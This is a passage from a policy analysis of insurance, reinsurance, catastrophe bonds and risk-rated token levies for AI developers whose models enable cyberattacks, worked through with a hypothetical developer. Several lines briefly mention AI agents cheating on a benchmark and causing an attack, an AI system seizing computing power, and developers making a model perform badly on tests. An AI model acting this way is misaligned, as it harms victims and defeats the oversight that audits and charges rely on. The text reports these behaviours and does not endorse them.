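Applying a war exclusion requires deciding who carried out the attack. Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents* quotes a standard clause under which the evidence may include a formal accusation by the government of the country where the affected computers are. But hostile governments hide their links to hackers, and the victim's government may take months to accuse anyone or stay silent for diplomatic reasons. If an attack hit 20 countries and only some of their governments blamed a state, victims with identical policies and losses could be treated differently. FDD notes that courts have not settled what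 counts as cyber war, and proposes limiting war exclusions to major combat between states within a clear geographic boundary.

These exclusions also affect developers. A clinic whose own insurer refuses to pay has more reason to sue the developer. If a mandate stops the developer's insurer from excluding state-backed attacks, the insurer's reinsurers may still exclude them. The insurer would then need enough capital to pay the whole claim itself.

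### Charging every developer after an accident

The United States has dealt with nuclear accidents through the Price-Anderson Act since 1957. Reactor owners take on all liability to the public, and the money comes in layers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes:

1. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. The owners of all 95 large commercial reactors then pay equal amounts of up to $158 million per reactor, whichever plant had the accident. A 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million.
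3. Above a total of about $16.3 billion, the industry owes nothing more, and Congress decides whether to pay the remaining victims.

No accident has gone beyond the first layer. The largest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million in current dollars. The second layer is therefore untested, and it could be slow because owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year. Collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years.

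Suppose five developers like the hypothetical one agreed to split any $3 billion top layer equally. Each would pay $600 million after an attack involving any of the five, so its expected cost would be 5 × 1% × $600 million, or $30 million a year. That is the right amount on average, but it depends only partly on the developer's own care. The $15 million precaution from earlier sections, which cuts the chance of the attack from 1% to 0.4%, would reduce the expected loss in this layer by $18 million. The developer would keep only $3.6 million of that saving, and its rivals would get the rest.

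The developer would also save $12 million on the premium for its $2 billion policy, assuming the insurer passed on its whole saving. The developer's total saving would be $15.6 million, just enough to make the precaution worth buying. If ten developers shared the layer, that total would fall to $13.8 million, and the developer would skip the precaution unless the others made it a condition of membership.

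Collecting the money from AI developers might be harder than collecting it from nuclear operators. Reactors usually earn money for decades, but an AI start-up may depend on investors who would stop funding it after a disaster. Developers could provide bank guarantees in advance. The government could also pay victims immediately and collect from the developers over several years.

Critics of Price-Anderson call its cap on liability a subsidy, while supporters say it gives victims more certain and perhaps faster payment than ordinary lawsuits. The cap could matter a great deal in a severe accident. Damages to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, have exceeded $90 billion.

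### Government reinsurance for terrorism

When insurers withdrew from terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a backstop, a government promise to pay part of the losses above what private insurers keep. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, and the government reimburses them after an attack that the Treasury Secretary has certified as terrorism. The Federal Insurance Office describes the steps:

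1. The industry's insured losses from certified attacks must exceed $200 million in a year.
2. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the types of insurance covered.
3. Above that, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%.
4. Neither pays for losses above a yearly total of $100 billion.
5. The government recovers its money by adding a surcharge to commercial policies, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. For most events it must collect 140% of what it spent.

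If a similar programme covered the hypothetical developer's top layer, the developer's insurer would pay $600 million of the $3 billion and the government would pay $2.4 billion. The government would then collect $3.36 billion through a surcharge on businesses across the country, including hospitals that had been attacked. The developer would bear only about $6 million of the $30 million expected yearly cost, through a higher premium for its insurer's share. If the surcharge fell only on AI developers, the scheme would work much like Price-Anderson, with the government lending the money.

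The deductible would also need a different formula. If an insurer's only policy was the developer's $2 billion policy, with a premium of $160 million, a deductible of 20% of premiums would be $32 million. The government would pay nearly $1.6 billion of the $2 billion that the mandate was supposed to put at private risk. A fixed deductible of $2 billion would avoid this.

The existing programme would seldom help after an AI-enabled attack. To certify an attack, the Secretary must find that people carried it out to coerce the public or influence the government. Attacks by criminals seeking a ransom don't meet that test, and neither do attacks by AI agents trying to cheat on a benchmark. The programme also excludes professional liability insurance, which often includes the errors and omissions policies that technology companies buy.

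### Three tiers for frontier AI

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining several of these ideas. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring smaller losses, and the federal government would reinsure catastrophic losses. To be eligible, developers would have to meet safety conditions, which the government could update as the technology changed.

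For the hypothetical developer, the private policy would pay $2 billion of the losses from the rare attack and the government would pay $3 billion. The pool would cover its share of the losses from the 200 ordinary attacks, which is $40 million a year. This is an odd use for a pool, because the developer can afford those losses itself. If every member paid the same contribution, a careless developer would pass much of its $40 million to the others. Price-Anderson uses its pool for losses that one company cannot pay, where sharing is more useful.

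The government's price for reinsurance determines whether the developer bears the $30 million expected cost of the top layer. Even if the reinsurance were free, the eligibility conditions could make the developer safer, but only to the extent that officials knew which precautions to require.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors can also provide the money, by buying catastrophe bonds. In the scheme proposed by AI Frontiers, a separate company would hold their money in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. Investors would get their money back when the bond matured unless a specified catastrophe had happened, in which case some or all of it would go towards the damage. Because the money would be set aside in advance, victims would not have to worry about an insurer going bankrupt.

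Investors want to be paid much more than the expected loss. The insurer Beazley sold the largest cyber catastrophe bond so far, worth $300 million, in three parts. According to Artemis, a publication that follows this market, the safest part had an expected loss of 0.82% a year and paid a 7% spread. The riskiest had an expected loss of 2.05% and paid 10.5%. AI Frontiers expects an AI bond to pay 10–14% for an expected loss of 2%.

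A $3 billion bond would cost the hypothetical developer $210 million a year at 7%, seven times the $30 million expected loss, and $420 million at 14%. The bond would also be far larger than the market has handled. Araullo reports in *Beazley adds $300m cyber cat bond as ILS strategy deepens* that Beazley had $670 million of cyber bonds in place after its latest sale. AI Frontiers estimates that five leading developers could start with $350–500 million of bonds between them and reach $3–5 billion within years. An AI disaster would probably lower AI share prices too, so investors who owned both the bonds and the shares would lose money on both.

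A bond's trigger determines when investors lose their money. The trigger for Beazley's bond is based on Beazley's own losses. For AI, a trigger based on court-awarded damages would match what the developer owed, but victims might wait years. A measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of a certain amount of computing power, would allow faster payment, but might happen without causing much harm. A trigger based on total losses across the industry would not require identifying the developer responsible, but it would weaken that developer's reason to be careful.

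With a fixed coupon, the developer would pay far more than the expected cost and still save nothing on this layer by taking precautions. AI Frontiers would adjust the coupon according to an independent safety index, which would reward precautions, perhaps too much. If the coupon stayed at seven times the expected loss, moving from the $15 million precaution to the $30 million one would save the developer $42 million a year on the bond while preventing only $10 million of harm.

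### Free and priced backstops

If the government covered the top layer for free, victims would gain $10 million a year in expected payments and the developer would gain $20 million. The developer's gain is a subsidy that would grow with the chance of an attack. At a 2% yearly chance, it would be $40 million.

The free backstop would also change the developer's decision about the $15 million precaution. Without a backstop, the precaution saves the developer $12 million on the premium and $12 million in payments from its own assets. With a free backstop, the precaution saves only the $12 million on the premium, which is less than it costs, so the developer would skip it. Taxpayers would then pay for losses from an attack that the mandate alone would have made less likely.

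If the government instead charged the developer $30 million a year, the developer would pay whether or not an attack happened, as with a levy. But a flat charge would still give it no reason to buy the precaution. To do that, the charge would have to fall to $12 million when the developer took it.

| Arrangement | Who pays the $3 billion | Developer's expected yearly cost for this layer | Total saving from the $15 million precaution |
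|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | Developer $2 billion, victims $1 billion | $20 million | $24 million |
| Pool of five developers | Each developer $600 million | $30 million | $15.6 million |
| Terrorism-style reinsurance | Insurer $600 million, then policyholders generally | $6 million | $15.6 million |
| Free government backstop | Taxpayers | Nothing | $12 million |
| Government backstop, flat charge | Government, from charges over time | $30 million | $12 million |
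| Government backstop, risk-based charge | Government, from charges over time | $30 million, or $12 million with the precaution | $30 million |
| Catastrophe bond, fixed coupon | Investors | $210–420 million | $12 million |

The $15 million precaution reduces expected harm by $30 million a year, and the developer saves that full amount only under the risk-based charge. Under that charge, the developer would make the best choice for society, which is to buy the $15 million precaution but not the $30 million one.

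A government can charge much less than a private insurer because it can borrow after a disaster instead of keeping $3 billion ready. If private investors wanted a 5% annual return on that capital, the same cover would cost about $180 million a year. The government could charge $30 million and break even on average, though taxpayers would be taking a risk without being paid for it.

The charge is difficult to set. If the yearly chance of the attack is between 0.1% and 5%, the right charge is between $3 million and $150 million. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, proposes compulsory government cover with fees based on a survey of experts, including the developers themselves. For a cyber backstop, FDD would at first collect the money only after a disaster, because it doubts that anyone could set an accurate premium without better data. For AI developers,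 a rough charge in advance seems better, because a bankrupt developer cannot pay afterwards. Even an inaccurate charge gives developers some reason to be careful if it falls as their safety improves.

Even if the government creates no backstop, a developer that expects to be rescued may already have some of that protection without paying for it.

### The debate over a federal cyber backstop

In November 2023, the Treasury tentatively concluded that any federal cyber backstop should focus on catastrophes, according to Claims Journal's *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2023). The Treasury and the federal cyber-defence agency CISA spent 2024 studying what form a backstop might take, according to a presentation by the Federal Insurance Office (2024). That July, BENS, a group of business executives, claimed in *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop* (2024)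 that the main stakeholders overwhelmingly supported a backstop.

Two reports in 2025 were more cautious. *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository* (Livesay, 2025) reports that the research organisation RAND found enough justification to explore federal support but stressed the need to collect incident data. The GAO concluded that cyberterrorism might not fit the terrorism programme and might need a separate one, with security requirements to limit moral hazard, according to *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* (Hermann).

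Insurers, regulators and customers disagreed when the Treasury asked for comments in 2026. State insurance regulators saw no general shortage of cyber cover like the shortage of terrorism cover after 2001. FDD also described the market as active and growing, but argued that private insurers could not spread the risk of a catastrophe. It proposed a separate programme that would start paying once industry-wide cyber losses passed a threshold, without requiring anyone to certify an attack as terrorism. Insurers would keep part of every loss and share anonymised incident data. But the programme would not cover risks that cyber policies already exclude as war, so some of the worst state-backed attacks would remain uninsured. In June, the Federal Insurance Office summarised both sides' arguments and said it would keep monitoring the market.

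Congress has concentrated on renewing the terrorism programme, which no certified attack has ever triggered (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Senator Elizabeth Warren supported renewal but called cyber unfinished business (Recamara, 2026, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*). On 8 December the House sent the president a bill extending the programme to 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*). Congress showed little interest in charging insurers for the programme. Hermann notes that a House committee voted 49–2 against an amendment that would have reduced the government's share of losses and ordered a study of an annual fee for insurers.

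A cyber backstop like FDD's could subsidise AI developers, because it would reimburse the insurers of attacked companies. If the government paid those insurers and nobody sued the developer, the developer would pay nothing towards the losses. The later surcharge would fall on insurance customers, many of them potential victims. To avoid this, Congress could let the government take over the insurers' claims against the developer, though those claims would be worth little under present liability law. Congress could also charge developers in advance for their expected share of the programme's cost.

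## Setting a levy on high-risk AI

A levy could charge the hypothetical developer for the $40 million of harm that ordinary attacks with its model cause each year, even though none of the 200 victims could prove causation in court. The developer would pay the levy on each unit of activity, so nobody would have to link a particular loss to a particular model. If a catastrophe later bankrupted the developer, it would already have paid something.

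A levy can also work faster than the courts. *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (Avi-Yonah, 2025) cites the copyright suit over Google's scanning of library books, which took ten years. But without a court to decide what each developer owes, the government needs a unit to charge for, a rate per unit and an agency that can collect the money.

### A flat charge per token

Developers usually bill customers by the token, a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. Suppose the hypothetical developer sells 500 trillion tokens a year. To collect the $90 million of expected harm estimated earlier, the government would charge

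$90 million ÷ 500 trillion tokens = $0.18 per million tokens

If the developer's average price is $5 per million tokens, its sales are $2.5 billion and the levy equals 3.6% of the price.

The levy would hardly deter attackers. A gang that uses 500 million tokens on an attack would pay at most $90 extra, while the share of the victim's loss attributed to the model is $200,000. All 200 attacks together would use 0.02% of the tokens. A token levy can therefore reduce misuse only by changing what the developer does.

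A flat rate gives the developer no reason to reduce its risk. If the developer halved that risk, expected harm would fall to $45 million a year, but it would still sell 500 trillion tokens and pay $90 million. Updating the rate every year would help only slightly if several developers paid the same one. With five identical developers, if one halved its risk, the industry's expected harm would fall from $450 million to $405 million, and the rate from $0.18 to $0.162. That developer would save $9 million by preventing $45 million of harm, and each of its four rivals would save $9 million without doing anything.

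The United States introduced a flat levy of this kind for oil spills in 1990, the year after the Exxon Valdez disaster. Congress set the tax at 5 cents a barrel and later raised it to 9 cents. The tax applies to crude oil arriving at refineries and to imported petroleum products. The money goes into a fund that pays for clean-up and compensates victims when the spiller is unknown or does not pay. Victims normally claim from the spiller first, and can claim from the fund if they have no settlement after 90 days. The fund can cover purely financial losses, such as a fishing crew's lost income, and then try to recover the money from the spiller.

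A refinery owes the same tax whether its oil arrives in a sound tanker or a leaky one, so the tax doesn't encourage safer shipping. The tanker's owner still has a reason to be careful, because the law makes the owner strictly liable for a spill, up to a limit. The tax therefore only has to raise money for the fund. Liability currently gives AI developers little reason to guard against misuse, so the levy itself has to give them one.

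### Rates that follow the risk

American deposit insurance is a better model for the rate. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays its insured depositors from a fund that banks pay into. Until 1993 every bank paid the same rate per dollar of deposits, however risky it was. The FDIC now charges each bank on roughly its total assets minus its capital, at a rate that depends on examiners' ratings and on financial measures such as the quality of its loans. Under the schedule that took effect in 2023, rates run from 2.5 to 42 cents a year per $100, so the riskiest banks pay almost 17 times the lowest rate.

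An AI levy could charge for tokens in the same way and set the rate according to audited safeguards. The table below uses the $15 million and $30 million precautions from earlier sections, which reduce only the harm from the rare attack. All amounts except the rate are in millions of dollars a year.

| Spending on audited safeguards (hypothetical) | Expected harm | Rate per million tokens | Levy | Levy plus safeguards | Total under a flat $0.18 |
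|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | $0.18 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 15 | 60 | $0.12 | 60 | 75 | 105 |
| 30 | 50 | $0.10 | 50 | 80 | 120 |

With the varying rate, the developer chooses the $15 million safeguards, which are also best for society. Under the flat rate, it buys none.

A dishonest developer could claim the discount without installing the safeguards, which would cut its costs from $75 million to $60 million. If auditors caught one such claim in four, the penalty would have to exceed $60 million, twice the levy the developer had avoided, to make honesty cheaper.

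*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that governments can introduce an AI tax quickly because companies already know how to file returns and tax authorities know how to audit them. This works for a tax on token counts, but a tax inspector cannot judge whether a test environment leaks. The tax authority could collect the money while a technical agency graded the safeguards, much as bank examiners grade banks for the FDIC. Congress could probably let the agency adjust the rates, because in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld a law under which a regulator sets the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies.

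Trout thinks alternatives to insurance, including tax schemes, duplicate what insurance already does. An insurer does have more reason than an agency to grade developers accurately, but it would charge developers nothing for most ordinary attacks.

Past incidents could also affect the rate. American unemployment insurance works this way through experience rating, which the Tax Foundation says gives firms different tax rates to discourage dismissals. A regulator could raise a developer's rate after a year with unusually many ordinary attacks, if it could tell which model the attackers had used.

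The levy rate should depend on risk even when the fund has plenty of money. From 1996 to 2006, a law largely stopped the FDIC from charging well-rated banks while its funds were above their target, and more than 90% of banks paid nothing. A developer that paid no levy would again have no reason to buy safeguards.

The $0.18 rate also assumes that the developer pays nothing else for these harms. If the developer already had a $2 billion insurance policy and paid the government to cover losses above that, those payments would already cover the rare attack. The levy should then collect only the $40 million for ordinary attacks, or $0.08 per million tokens.

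### What to count

Tokens are convenient to count, but they are a poor measure of danger. The main alternatives have different weaknesses:

| Unit | How closely it tracks cyber harm | How easy it is to measure | How a firm could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, because it measures the effort of building a model and not its use | Fairly easy, from chip and cloud records | Train abroad or use more efficient methods |
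| Tokens sold | Loosely, because almost all tokens are harmless | Easy, from billing records | Put more text into each token |
| Revenue | Loosely, because attackers can use free accounts | Easy, from company accounts | Sell AI in a bundle with other products |
| High-risk deployments | Closely, if the definition is good | Hard, because the firm has to report them | Relabel them or combine several into one |
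| Measured cyber capability | Closely for what a model could do, but not for how well its developer controls it | Fairly hard, because tests soon go out of date | Make the model do badly on the test |

A compute tax suits other purposes better. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses taxing the number of computing operations to penalise inefficiency, which makes sense if the harm is pollution from power stations. But if a developer trains an equally good hacking model with half the compute, its tax halves and the danger doesn't change. A tax on training also stays the same however many customers the model gets.

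Even tokens are hard to define in law. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asking how anyone would identify a single one. Developers also choose how their models split text into tokens. If the hypothetical developer put 25% more text into each token, it would need 20% fewer tokens for the same work and would save $18 million in levy without making anyone safer. A revenue charge avoids this problem, but a company that sells AI as part of an office software package can decide how much of the price to attribute to the AI.

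A flat token charge also raises prices by the largest percentage for the cheapest models, which are usually the least capable at hacking. A charge of $0.18 per million tokens is 60% of the price of a model that costs $0.30 per million, but 1.2% of the price of one that costs $15. Some customers would switch to a more capable model than they needed.

Basing the levy on both tokens and measured capability would fix this. Suppose 100 trillion of the developer's tokens come from a model that hacks better than any downloadable one and accounts for all of the $90 million. The regulator could charge $0.90 per million tokens for that model and nothing for the others. As downloadable models caught up, the attributable share would shrink and so would the charge. A developer could save up to $90 million a year by making its model look weak, so the regulator would have to run its own tests, using tasks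 the developer had not seen and with the model's safeguards switched off.

### Internal tests, downloads and foreign developers

A levy on sales would not have applied to the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was using its own models. For internal work, it would be better to charge for each high-risk deployment, as in the first section's example of $10,000 per hacking test, or $2,000 with proper isolation. The rule would have to define a test carefully. OpenAI had about 1,200 agents exchanging messages in July, and a developer could count all of that as one test. Charging for each hour that each agent runs would be harder to avoid, though it would still depend on the developer's records.

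Developers of downloadable models may not sell any tokens. A government could instead charge them when they publish the weights, based on the expected harm the release would add until someone else published an equally capable model. If a release would add $40 million a year in expected harm, and an equally capable model would follow six months later, the charge would be $20 million. A large company could pay that, but the research group from earlier sections, which has $10 million in assets, could not. It would have to keep its model private or publish it from another country.

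The government could also charge cloud companies that run downloadable models for their customers, because these companies can count the tokens and check who is using the model. People who run a model on their own machines, including criminal gangs, would still pay nothing. If the levy on hosted models were $0.90 on a $5 price, the 18% difference would push some customers towards models with no filters or monitoring. This is a good reason to keep the rate close to the attributable share, which is low when similar models are free to download.

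Avi-Yonah would charge foreign developers according to where their models' users are, since a mass of consumers can't move as easily as servers and programmers. The European Union already collects value-added tax (a form of sales tax) from foreign companies that sell digital services to its consumers. Auditing foreign companies is harder than taxing their sales. IPPR, a British think tank, warned that Britain would struggle to make foreign AI companies submit to continuous audits, and that a tax on AI tokens in Britain alone could put British businesses at a disadvantage, according to The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026).

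Avi-Yonah chooses the users' location mainly because users are the people a country most wants to protect. This reasoning works for false answers, but cyberattacks mostly harm people who are not users. If a gang in one country pays for a model and uses it to attack a hospital in another, the gang's government would collect the levy and the hospital's government would get nothing. Countries would need an agreement to share the money.

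### Customers and defenders

Faivre and Cen point out that developers may pass the levy on to customers by raising prices, and that corrective taxes often work this way because people then buy less of a harmful product. Here, however, the higher price would mostly reduce harmless use. If the hypothetical developer raised its price by the full 3.6% and customers cut their use by the same percentage, they would give up about 18 trillion tokens of work a year. Attackers would hardly notice the extra $90 per attack.

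ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that a tax on computing power would slow the productivity gains from AI. This objection is strongest against a flat charge, which reduces useful work and gives developers no reason to be safer. Charging careless developers a higher rate improves safety even when developers can raise prices. If most of the industry pays $0.12 and one careless developer pays $0.18, that developer has to absorb the extra $0.06 or charge more than its rivals.

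Defenders would still pay too much. A security company that uses 1 trillion tokens a year to look for software flaws would pay up to $180,000 at the flat rate. If it needed the most capable model, at $0.90 per million tokens, it could pay $900,000. The government could refund the levy to defenders that it or the developer had vetted. If they used 5% of the most capable model's 100 trillion tokens, the refunds would cost $4.5 million a year. Criminals would try to pass as defenders, but the vetting could be the same as for developers' restricted cyber-defence programmes, where wrongly approving a criminal already does far more damage than wrongly paying a refund would.

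### What governments and scholars have proposed

No country appears to have adopted a levy that prices the cyber risk of AI, and no bill in Congress appears to propose one. Most AI tax proposals have other aims. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on chips, data centres, tokens, robots and layoffs, among others, but none specifically on a model's ability to hack. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* criticises lawmakers for starting to choose between taxes without settling what a tax should achieve.

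The bill closest in form to a token levy, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), is meant to pay for jobs. Three House Democrats introduced it on 6 August, and it went to two committees. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater, and the rates would increase if unemployment rose above 5%. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use.

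The hypothetical developer would pay $75 million a year at 3%. That is close to the $90 million of harm only by coincidence, because the bill would charge the developer more if unemployment rose but no less if the developer halved its cyber risk. A company using an open-weight model would pay only if it used the model to cut workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). An attack with downloaded weights would therefore not increase what anyone owes. In May, the investor Mark Cuban proposed a charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens that would exempt open-source models, Digital Today reported. At 50 cents, the hypothetical developer would owe $250 million.

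Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes two other federal proposals. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill would charge large data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and Senator Ron Wyden's proposal would tax data-centre operators' receipts. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax of 50% of the largest AI companies' shares, which would go into a public fund. It has been with the Senate Finance Committee since June, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). Virginia's lawmakers have already approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, Faivre and Cen report. None of these charges would depend on how well a developer protected outsiders from cyberattacks.

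Avi-Yonah proposes taxing AI systems according to the harm they do. Governments would score each system on indices of problems such as false answers and copyright infringement, and use the scores to set its income tax rate. One index could cover cyber harms. To separate the system from a company's other business, owners would be fully liable for it unless they put it in its own corporation, which Avi-Yonah expects all of them to do. That would make the tax easier to calculate, but victims would have to seek compensation from a company that might own little besides the model. An income tax also raises nothing from companies that make no profit. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A charge per token would apply whether or not a company made a profit.

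The most developed proposal, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (2026), relies mainly on rewards. They argue that American politicians will reject rules that seem to slow their own companies in a race with China, and that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable. They propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and the recapture of tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. Narotzki, who reviewed an earlier draft, also describes surcharges for preventable risks, including systems that foreseeably harm critical infrastructure. These surcharges come closest to a levy on cyber risk, but someone would have to decide which risks were preventable.

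A reward can work where liability alone is too weak. A 25% credit would reduce the cost of the $15 million precaution to $11.25 million, just below the $12 million a year that it saves the hypothetical developer under strict liability. But taxpayers would pay the other $3.75 million, and the credit would give the developer no reason to run fewer dangerous tests. A company with no taxable profits might also have to wait years to use an ordinary tax credit.

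Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked Congress in 2025 for a 25% tax credit for AI security research. The group's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) argued that commercial pressure leads companies to favour quick releases over safety research. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on AI security research than the year before and publish its findings, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Congress passed its main tax bill in July 2025 without the credit.

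*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) suggests giving customers a credit of perhaps 10% per token for using certified systems. For the hypothetical developer's customers, that would cost the government $250 million a year, far more than the $90 million of cyber harm, so the credit would have to prevent a lot of other harm to be worthwhile. Arbel accepts that it can be difficult to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, but doubts that companies would go to much trouble to disguise capabilities work as safety research, since they already spend so much on capabilities. That seems too optimistic, because a company could benefit just by relabelling research it was already doing.

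Subsidies can also expose the public to losses. *SSRN Review Roundup Harpaz Reviews Eyal's Taxation as Public Hedging* (Harpaz, 2026) summarises the argument that tax incentives turn the public into an involuntary insurer, because the government absorbs part of the cost when a project fails or harms others. Taking back the tax benefits afterwards would help, but it wouldn't work if a disaster had bankrupted the developer.

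A levy has a political advantage over most safety laws. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, which avoids a Senate filibuster. However, Senate rules allow opponents to strike provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A flat token charge might therefore pass without the audits that would make it useful.

### Where the money should go

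The developer has the same reason to be careful wherever the levy money goes, so deciding where to spend it is mostly a question of fairness and of what else the money could pay for. Faivre and Cen warn that tax revenue doesn't automatically reach the people harmed, so the statute has to reserve it for them.

Compensating victims would be fairest, but after ordinary attacks it would be hard to tell which victims to pay. If the fund could identify the 200 victims of attacks that used the developer's model, it could pay each $200,000. If instead criminals carry out 2,000 similar attacks a year and nobody can tell which model each gang used, splitting the $40 million equally would give each victim $20,000, or 2% of a $1 million loss. The fund would also have to check ten times as many claims.

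Public cyber defence is probably a better use for most of the $40 million. Ordinary good practice would stop most AI-assisted attacks, so each dollar spent on basic security at small hospitals, or on repairing widely used free software, could prevent more than a dollar of loss. The levy could also pay for the defensive work that benefits people other than the developer's customers. Some of it could go to uninsured victims in serious difficulty.

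The $50 million a year for the rare attack should stay in reserve for victims, but it would take 100 years to accumulate the $5 billion attributable to the model. If the attack came after ten years, the fund would hold $500 million. It would need the right to borrow from the government, and the whole industry would have to repay the loan through later payments.

Paying the levy into general funds would be simplest, and would let a government spend the money wherever it was most useful. But victims would compete with every other public need for the money, and a finance ministry might resist discounts for safer developers to protect its revenue. An agency funded by the levy would have a similar problem, since its budget would shrink as developers became safer. If ordinary taxation covered the agency's basic costs, it could lower a developer's rate without having to lay off staff.

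## Whether cyber insurance has improved security

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to grow the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, give discounts to customers that took them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a government could rewrite its rules. The case for making frontier AI developers buy insurance rests on a similar hope, and cyber insurance is the closest test of it so far.

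Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that cyber insurance has done little to improve security, despite hopes that it would. The market grew, but in their account insurers mostly helped customers pay for breaches and avoid liability for them.

### Why insurers learned so little

Cyber insurance began with lawsuits over stolen personal data. In 2002, California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen, and those people began to sue. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute found that breached companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers sold cover for those costs, and the notification laws gave them some data for setting prices.

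Insurers had much less data when they began to cover ransomware and other attacks. Companies did not have to report these attacks, and most kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Congress did not pass a reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff think it could have come 20 years earlier if the government had not expected insurers to collect the data.

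In cyber insurance, unlike fire insurance, old claims were also a poor guide to new ones, because attackers change their methods when their targets improve their defences.

Insurers relied on questionnaires to judge each customer's security. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Since insurers could not tell good security from bad, most set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent $200,000 on better security would pay the same premium as before.

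Insurers could have sent experts to test each customer's systems, but testing is expensive and customers dislike it. Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep assessments light, and that strict insurers risked losing business to lenient ones. Tom Baker and Anja Shortland, who interviewed industry insiders about ransomware for *Insurance and enterprise*, add that tight underwriting holds back insurers' own business as well as their customers'. They point out that insurers instead reduce the loss after an attack. In a theoretical model in *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, insurance in most cases leads a company to spend less on preventing breaches and more on limiting the damage.

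Shauhin Talesh, a law professor, studied the cyber insurance industry by attending its conferences, interviewing people who work in it and reading insurers' manuals. In "Data Breach, Privacy, and Cyber Insurance" (2018), Talesh described insurers as "compliance managers" that help customers follow privacy law and respond to breaches. In a 2021 article that Trout quotes, Talesh and Bryan Cunningham found that technology and data were changing how insurers advertised and priced policies, but had a minimal and "largely symbolic" effect on insurers' behaviour. Fieldwork like this is good evidence of what insurers do, but it does not measure whether their customers have fewer breaches.

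In a survey reported by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, 32.5% of respondents were unaware of any free risk management services in their cyber policies.

### Lawyers and the lessons of a breach

A company and its insurer can learn from a breach which safeguards failed. Insurers strongly influence who investigates, because they usually pay for the work. For *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response*, Woods and Böhme (2021) interviewed 29 experts and examined 480 partnerships between 24 insurers and the specialist firms that respond to breaches. Their follow-up with colleagues, *Lessons Lost*, drew on 69 interviews and found that insurers sent the work to a few firms, often with a lawyer in charge.

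The lawyers often slowed the response. They told investigators not to write formal reports or record the steps needed to fix the problem, and they restricted access to any documents that existed. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, trace the lawyers' dominance partly to legal privilege, the rule that can keep work done for a lawyer out of a later lawsuit. The security company CrowdStrike found that outside lawyers requested 49% of its investigations, according to Dark Reading's *Breach Response Shift*.

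This makes sense for a company that expects a class action, but it makes the next breach more likely. Trout, who is much more hopeful about insurance, accepts that lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the hacked company. Insurers' own claims files may not record which safeguards were in place, so even an insurer with thousands of claims could be unable to tell which safeguards prevent breaches.

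Schwarcz and Wolff expect all of this to happen again with AI. Companies do not have to report most AI incidents, the technology changes quickly, and few insurers employ people who can assess it. Experts also agree less about how to make an AI system safe than about how to secure an office network. Insurers would therefore set premiums by a company's size and sector again, and focus on limiting lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require audits, tests and incident reports, though they admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties.

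### The ransomware losses and what followed

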